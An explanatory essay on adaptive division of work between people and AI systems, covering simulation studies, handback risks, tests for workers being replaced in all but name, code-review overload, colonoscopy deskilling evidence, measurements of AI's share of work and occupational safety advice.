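Dickerson and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed 123 papers, which they found by screening 8,729 publications by title and checking reference lists. Their review is a December 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Of the 123 papers, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, and all 111 favoured letting the division of work change during operation (dynamic allocation) over keeping it fixed. They credited dynamic allocation with better situation awareness, more manageable workload, less loss of skill, and fewer delays and errors when control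 is transferred.

Most of the papers favored letting people start the shift, partly to avoid surprises. Many also favored moderate automation and warned against automating everything possible. Some proposed triggering shifts based on physiological or performance measures, while others proposed using the number of tasks or how fast they arrive. Designers can set thresholds in advance from simulations, or the system can respond to live measurements.

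The unanimity among the 111 papers is limited evidence, because Dickerson and colleagues counted what the papers recommended and did not combine their results. Johnson's null findings show that the experimental results are more mixed. The review also excluded driving research as too different from running a reactor. Its preference for human-started shifts is hard to apply during overload, when the person is least able to start one. It makes more sense for work that changes predictably, such as a planned shutdown.

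The review also reports gaps in the NRC's own guidance. An earlier assessment had found it sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor adaptive systems and detect failures, but not for the design of the possible configurations, the conditions that trigger a shift, or operators' changing roles. A company that wants to install adaptive automation in a nuclear control room therefore has little detailed guidance on what should trigger a shift, one of the hardest things to get right.

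### HAAS, a simulated test of allocation rules

*HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) presents a system that divides software and manufacturing work between one person and one AI. The system first scores each subtask on how repetitive, technical, creative and ambiguous it is, and how much contact with people it requires. Fixed rules then limit what the AI may do. For example, a rule may reserve safety supervision for the person. Within those limits, a learning algorithm picks one of five arrangements, from the person working alone to the AI working alone, and favours those that have worked well on similar subtasks.

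HAAS also tracks the person's fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1. When the person leads and the AI assists, the AI's share of a moderately complex subtask rises from 20% at a fatigue of 0.5 to 38% at 0.8. The algorithm's reward weights the person's well-being at 40%, quality at 30%, time at 20% and cost at 10%.

Pelechano and colleagues tested HAAS entirely in simulation, using a catalogue of 50 subtasks. They did 30 runs at each of five levels of rules, and each run covered eight work cycles of four subtasks.

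| Rules | Software: cost per feature | Software: fatigue | Software: AI works alone | Manufacturing: cost per batch | Manufacturing: fatigue | Manufacturing: AI works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €161 | 0.73 | 56% | €147 | 0.93 | 40% |
| Light | €162 | 0.74 | 55% | €145 | 0.91 | 39% |
| Moderate | €185 | 0.74 | 23% | €151 | 0.89 | 15% |
| Strong | €199 | 0.76 | 0% | €139 | 0.84 | 3% |
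| Very strong | €244 | 0.96 | 0% | €145 | 0.89 | 3% |

Stricter rules mainly shifted work from the AI alone to the AI under supervision. This raised costs in software, but in manufacturing strong rules gave the lowest cost and the least fatigue. Having no rules was cheapest in four of the eight scenarios, and strong rules were cheapest in the other four. In 16-cycle runs, moderate rules beat no rules in both standard scenarios, perhaps because the algorithm had more time to learn.

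Having the AI do everything was far cheaper than any of these, at about €39 per feature and €65 per batch. But this result follows largely from the assumptions. The simulated AI cost €2 an hour in software, compared with €50 for the person, and never got tired.

The results are less informative about overload than they look. At the basic rate, fatigue rises by 0.07 per hour of work, so it takes about five hours to reach 0.35, the point at which it begins to increase the AI's share. HAAS therefore responds more to a long day than to a sudden rush. The closest scenario to a rush is a software team facing a deadline, and the paper's comparisons for it conflict. Having no rules was the cheapest of the five levels in one comparison, but moderate rules reduced the cost from €255 to €217 in another.

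No real workers took part, and the rates at which the simulated person tires, loses trust or loses skill are default values, not measurements. Pelechano and colleagues say that preliminary runs with real language models produced similar rankings, but the person was still simulated. They present HAAS as a way to compare rules before using them, which seems reasonable. An employer could use it to discard an obviously bad rule, but would still need a trial with staff to choose a good one.

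### When the person returns cold

A planned handback happens after the load has fallen, so the person has time to catch up. An unplanned handback is dangerous when the AI fails in the middle of a rush. *Intuitive interaction flow* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how people who have only been supervising must switch almost instantly from a quiet, low-pressure state to demanding work.

Even an operator who kept some of the work can be unprepared to take over the rest. At 120 alarms an hour, the operator in the earlier example handles 24 and knows little about the 96 that the AI is handling. If the AI stops, the operator receives all 120 but can clear only 30, so the backlog grows by 90 an hour. If the operator first spends five minutes finding out what the AI has done, ten more alarms arrive, which take 20 minutes to clear even if no others follow. Under the load formula, the AI's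 share is largest when the load is highest, which is also when the operator is least able to take the work back.

Handing work to the AI for only short periods might help, because the operator would have less to catch up on. But short periods conflict with the wide gap between thresholds that prevents rapid switching. A designer could keep the gap and, during a long period, return a few alarms to the operator at intervals, when the operator has time for them.

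Most triggers respond to strain or mistakes that have already appeared, but another approach is to predict how well the person would cope. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) examined whether workload, fatigue and trust could predict how quickly and accurately people would detect conflicts between aircraft after automation failed in simulated air traffic control. If such predictions prove reliable, a system could return some work before the person loses track of it.

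Where possible, the AI should hand work back in stages. It could return one group of alarms at a time, with a list of what it has done and what is still unresolved, and keep the rest until the operator confirms taking over. This does not work if the AI fails completely, so the plant also needs another way to reduce the load, such as slowing the process or calling in a second operator. Calling in a second operator is possible only if the plant has not cut that post because the AI was handling the busy periods.

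## Whether workers end up replaced in all but name

Adaptive allocation is supposed to move work to the AI only during busy periods, but the shift may become permanent. An employer might introduce the AI to help at peak times, come to depend on it all the time, and end up with a replacement system that people still call an assistant or a partner.

This claim has two parts, and either could be true without the other. One is that temporary shifts of work become permanent. The other is that the remaining workers suffer effective replacement, which means they keep their posts and formal responsibility but no longer affect outcomes. A plant could permanently give the AI half its alarms while its operators still do real work on the other half. A claims reviewer could simply approve whatever the AI decides from the first day, even if no temporary shift of work came before.

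### Four tests of effective replacement

| Test | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Decisions that a person makes, out of all decisions in the function | Close to zero, or only trivial decisions |
| Influence | How often the outcome differs from what the AI alone would have produced | Almost never, even when the AI is wrong |
| Taking the work back | Whether staff can perform the function to the required standard with the AI off | They can't, or nobody has tried |
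| Staffing | Whether the rota covers the normal load without the AI | It doesn't |

The influence test is closest to the definition, but like an override rate, it means little without an estimate of the AI's errors. An operator who changes five of 1,000 responses has caught every mistake if the AI made five, but only a tenth of them if it made 50. The plant should also consider the value of the changes, since one correction a year may justify the operator's job if it prevents an explosion.

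The share of decisions made by people shows how much of the work has moved to the AI, provided that the plant leaves out decisions people merely signed. The last two tests show whether the employer could reverse the arrangement. A worker who fails only those two still has a real job, but the employer can no longer do without the AI.

### One operator fewer

In the control room, each operator can clear 30 alarms an hour but should be busy at most 80% of the time, so each can take 24 an hour and two can take 48. If 40 alarms arrive in a normal hour, the AI gets none of them under the load formula. If the plant removes one operator, the AI gets 1 − 24/40 = 40% of the alarms in every normal hour under the same formula.

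| | Two operators | One operator |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share at 40 alarms an hour | 0% | 40% |
| AI's share at 80 alarms an hour | 40% | 70% |
| If the AI fails at 40 an hour | The operators keep up | The backlog grows by 10 an hour |
| If the AI fails at 80 an hour | The backlog grows by 20 an hour | The backlog grows by 50 an hour |

Adaptive allocation hides the understaffing because the remaining operator is busy 80% of the time and no alarms are waiting, as in an ordinary rush with a full crew. Without the AI, ten alarms an hour would pile up, and managers would know by the end of the first shift that they needed a second operator.

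A record of the AI's share over a whole day would show the difference. Suppose the plant has 80 alarms an hour for two hours a day and 40 an hour the rest of the time, or 1,040 in total. The AI handles 64 of them (about 6%) when there are two operators and 464 (about 45%) when there is one.

The AI has replaced the absent colleague but not the remaining operator, who still decides more than half of the alarms and affects what happens to them. Replacing the colleague may even be reasonable, because the AI in the earlier routing example handled routine alarms better than the operators did. But a plant that thinks it has only bought help for busy periods may not test what happens when the AI fails, as it presumably would if it had openly replaced an operator.

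### Reviews that take a second

A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna describes reviewers who fail the influence test. The complaint, filed in federal court in California in July 2023, concerns a program called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the procedure. According to the complaint, Cigna's doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. They allegedly rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

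Cigna disputes this account and says PxDx is simple sorting software that speeds up payment and is not AI. In 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, which doesn't establish that the allegations are true. If they are, doctors actually made hardly any of the decisions recorded as theirs.

A Dutch appeal court did reach a finding of this kind in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic. The two court cases support the second part of the claim, that a person can hold a post without affecting outcomes, but not the first, because neither began as relief for overloaded staff.

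### More code than people can review

The first part is easier to see at software companies. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

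| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The percentages understate how much code passed without human review. For every 1,000 pull requests before, there were about 3,100 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 110 to about 990. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 390 to roughly 650. But the load per reviewer doubled, and most of the extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

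This resembles the control room with one operator too few. Work arrived faster than people could handle it, the company moved much of the checking to AI, and the checking had not moved back when the data ended. The volume of work had not fallen by then, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have resumed the checking once it did. The shift could have become permanent without anyone at the company planning it, because the target counted merged pull requests and careful reviews didn't add to that number.

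It is harder to say whether the reviewers had become a formality, because a silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-authored changes led to unusually many bug fixes. But these measures would miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The review figures also describe only one company, which gave its staff unlimited AI tools, and the study did not isolate the cause of the change.

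Open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, and later fell below 30%, so part of the difference predates the agents.

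People who review AI-written code may examine it more closely than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated than when a human wrote it. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people often steer an automated reviewer instead of checking the code themselves. Human influence may therefore be concentrating on fewer changes, and an average across all changes would not show this.

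### Whether people can still do the work without the AI

If Bainbridge is right that automation takes away the practice people need for emergencies, workers will gradually fail the third test. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still does the examination and decides what to remove, so the system is supplemental.

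Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Afterwards the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared only unaided examinations, 795 from the three months before the AI arrived and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

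The drop may have other causes. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection, but the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The statistical analysis adjusted for both sex and age. The average number of adenomas per examination and the number of cancers found did not change significantly. Sánchez, whose review found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study, adds that seasonal changes could also explain a before-and-after difference.

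A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
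| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after the AI was removed, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish fall. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they hardly relied on it, their skills had little reason to decline. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their extra practice could have hidden some harm from the AI.

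The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. They used different AI products and different measures, and Yuichi Mori worked on both. Together they make a large, general loss of skill within months look unlikely, but a smaller loss among doctors who rely heavily on the AI remains possible. Neither study provides much evidence about someone who hasn't done the work unaided for five years.

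Aviation has dealt with this for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Control-room operators may likewise lose the ability to work out which valve to close long before they forget how to close it.

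### Shifts that end, and jobs that remain

A temporary shift of work can end on time, as in the assembly system that Dickerson and colleagues describe and the 1996 experiment on monitoring. But in an experiment, the researchers decide when the shift of work ends, and no jobs are cut between sessions. In the control-room example, the rota makes the shift of work permanent, so only records from real workplaces over several years could show how often this happens.

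Employment in radiology is often cited against the claim that workers end up replaced in all but name, since radiologists have had AI products for longer than most professions. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, 4% more than the year before, and that radiologists earned about 48% more on average than in 2015. Demand for scans has grown, and radiologists do much besides reading images.

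These figures are good evidence against ordinary replacement, at least up to 2025, but weak evidence against effective replacement, because a worker who no longer affects outcomes is still counted as employed. A hospital could hire more radiologists each year while each of them changed fewer of the AI's conclusions. To rule that out, the hospital would need to record how often the radiologists' readings differ from the AI's and which reading turns out to be correct.

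### Measuring the AI's share

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published one of the few regular measurements of how much work an AI does. Its index covers the company's own AI research and development and uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

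In the terms used here, AL3 is mostly partnership, while AL4 can be either partnership or replacement with monitoring, depending on what the supervisor does. A supervisor who rewrites a fifth of Claude's output is a partner, but one who changes one result in 500 and misses most of the errors has been replaced in all but name. Both would count towards the 26%.

The index therefore provides some evidence on the first test and almost none on the other three. It doesn't report how often supervisors change the result, whether staff could do the work without Claude, or whether the company has hired on the assumption that Claude is running. It also measures shares of work, not shares of decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 programming sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude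 made most of those about how to do it. A single percentage would hide that division, and the people who choose the goal may have much more influence than their share of the work suggests.

The figures on monitoring also need care, because the checks look for dangerous behaviour and don't show how thoroughly staff review the quality of Claude's ordinary work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flags some 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. The developers in the study by He and colleagues faced the same pressure.

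Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. Records are probably better evidence than staff impressions. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. But a company that rates its own work with its own product still needs an outside check. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could report the missing figures by taking a random sample of tasks that Claude led and comparing Claude's first version of each with the one the company used.

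### Limits on how much work may move

An employer could limit how much work the AI takes and for how long. But a cap on the AI's share of the work in each hour would fail when people most need help. At 120 alarms an hour, one operator needs the AI to take 80% of them, which leaves 24 for the operator. A 50% cap would leave 60.

A limit on the monthly total is more useful. Suppose the AI may take at most 10% of a month's alarms as overload relief, which is 3,120 alarms in a 30-day month. It takes 1,920 when there are two operators, but with only one it reaches the limit on the seventh day. Managers should then have to either hire someone or admit that they are replacing an operator and test the system as a replacement. The AI should stay on, because alarms would still be arriving.

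This would detect a permanent shift but not a review that is only a formality. Managers could stay within the limit by having the operator click "approve" on alarms the AI has already handled and counting those clicks as human decisions. The plant would also have to measure how much the operator influences what is decided.

### Scheduled manual work and full staffing

Regular work without the AI should help people keep their skills. The 1996 experiment gives this some support, since monitoring improved after ten minutes of manual work. In the Polish colonoscopy study, however, doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the AI after it arrived (648 of 1,382), and detection fell anyway. If the AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work is not enough by itself, and people may also need to know how well they are doing. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*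 describes how airline simulator instructors routinely introduce faults so that pilots practise diagnosing a problem as well as flying by hand.

Manual work also needs enough people. Two operators can keep up if the control room switches the AI off for a normal hour, but one operator alone ends the hour with ten alarms waiting. Managers of understaffed plants will be tempted to cancel the practice, although those plants need it most.

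Staffing for operation without the AI is the most direct safeguard, because it passes the fourth test by definition and makes the third easier to pass. It is also the most expensive. Each operator can handle 24 alarms an hour, so the normal load of 40 takes two operators and a rush of 80 takes four. A plant that keeps the second operator gives up the entire saving from cutting the post. A reasonable compromise would be to staff for the normal load and have a separate plan for AI failures during a rush. Even that may cost more than it is worth where a failure would do little harm.

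None of the studies described here tested whether monthly limits or staffing rules keep workers from being replaced in all but name. The case for these measures rests on the arithmetic, which shows what they would detect but not whether managers would follow them.

### Workers' say over the division of work

Workers who can take tasks back from a machine should be harder to sideline. Tausch, Kluge and Adolph (2020), in *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, describe a worker who builds electrical switchgear alongside a robot. The worker chooses a task, and the robot starts on the next one. The worker can take over a task if the robot's work isn't good enough, or give the robot more to do if the worker's hands are tired. Tausch and colleagues expect this kind of control to support motivation, learning and cooperation, and warn that fully automated task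 allocation could lead to overreliance and loss of competence. They present their model as a hypothetical guide for future research and did not test it on workers.

Control over individual tasks may also not be enough. The developers in the study by He and colleagues decided when to start using AI and how heavily, and reviewers chose to approve changes without comment, but they made those choices under a company-wide target and with twice as many reviews to do. A worker who may take back any task but has no time to do so has the same problem as a supervisor whose veto expires too soon. Workers therefore also need a say over targets, staffing and time for review, which individuals can seldom negotiate alone. Works councils or unions could ask for the AI's monthly share and the results of any exercise with the AI switched off, since these figures would show a cut in staffing that is not visible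 in the daily workload.

### What occupational safety bodies advise

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) treats these changes as a workplace hazard. *Algorithms and the future of work* (Howard, 2022), written when Howard directed NIOSH, lists loss of autonomy, more intense work and displacement among the risks of algorithms and robots. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, by Sadowski and Howard, explains that software cannot create a new physical hazard by itself, but can directly harm workers psychologically by changing how their work is organised and which skills it requires.

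They distinguish controls that an employer can apply by redesigning the work, such as staffing and manual practice, from those that only the software's developer can apply, such as a record of what the AI would have done alone. They also suggest training, joint evaluations by developers and safety staff, independent audits, certification, and a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe to operate. A safety case could be particularly useful here, because an employer would have to state how many people the plant needs when the AI is off and show that they can cope.

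The evidence for this advice is thin. Sadowski based his framework on an informal literature review and conversations with researchers and practitioners, and presents it as a starting point. The advice also covers AI hazards in general, so it doesn't specify how much manual work is enough or how large a share of the work the AI may take. Evidence is also lacking for factory systems, where Khan and colleagues found that developers often call adaptive systems "human-centric" without showing any measurable benefit to workers. Researchers could gather better evidence by applying the four tests at several workplaces before an AI system arrives and again some years later, and comparing sites that adopted a safeguard with sites that did not.
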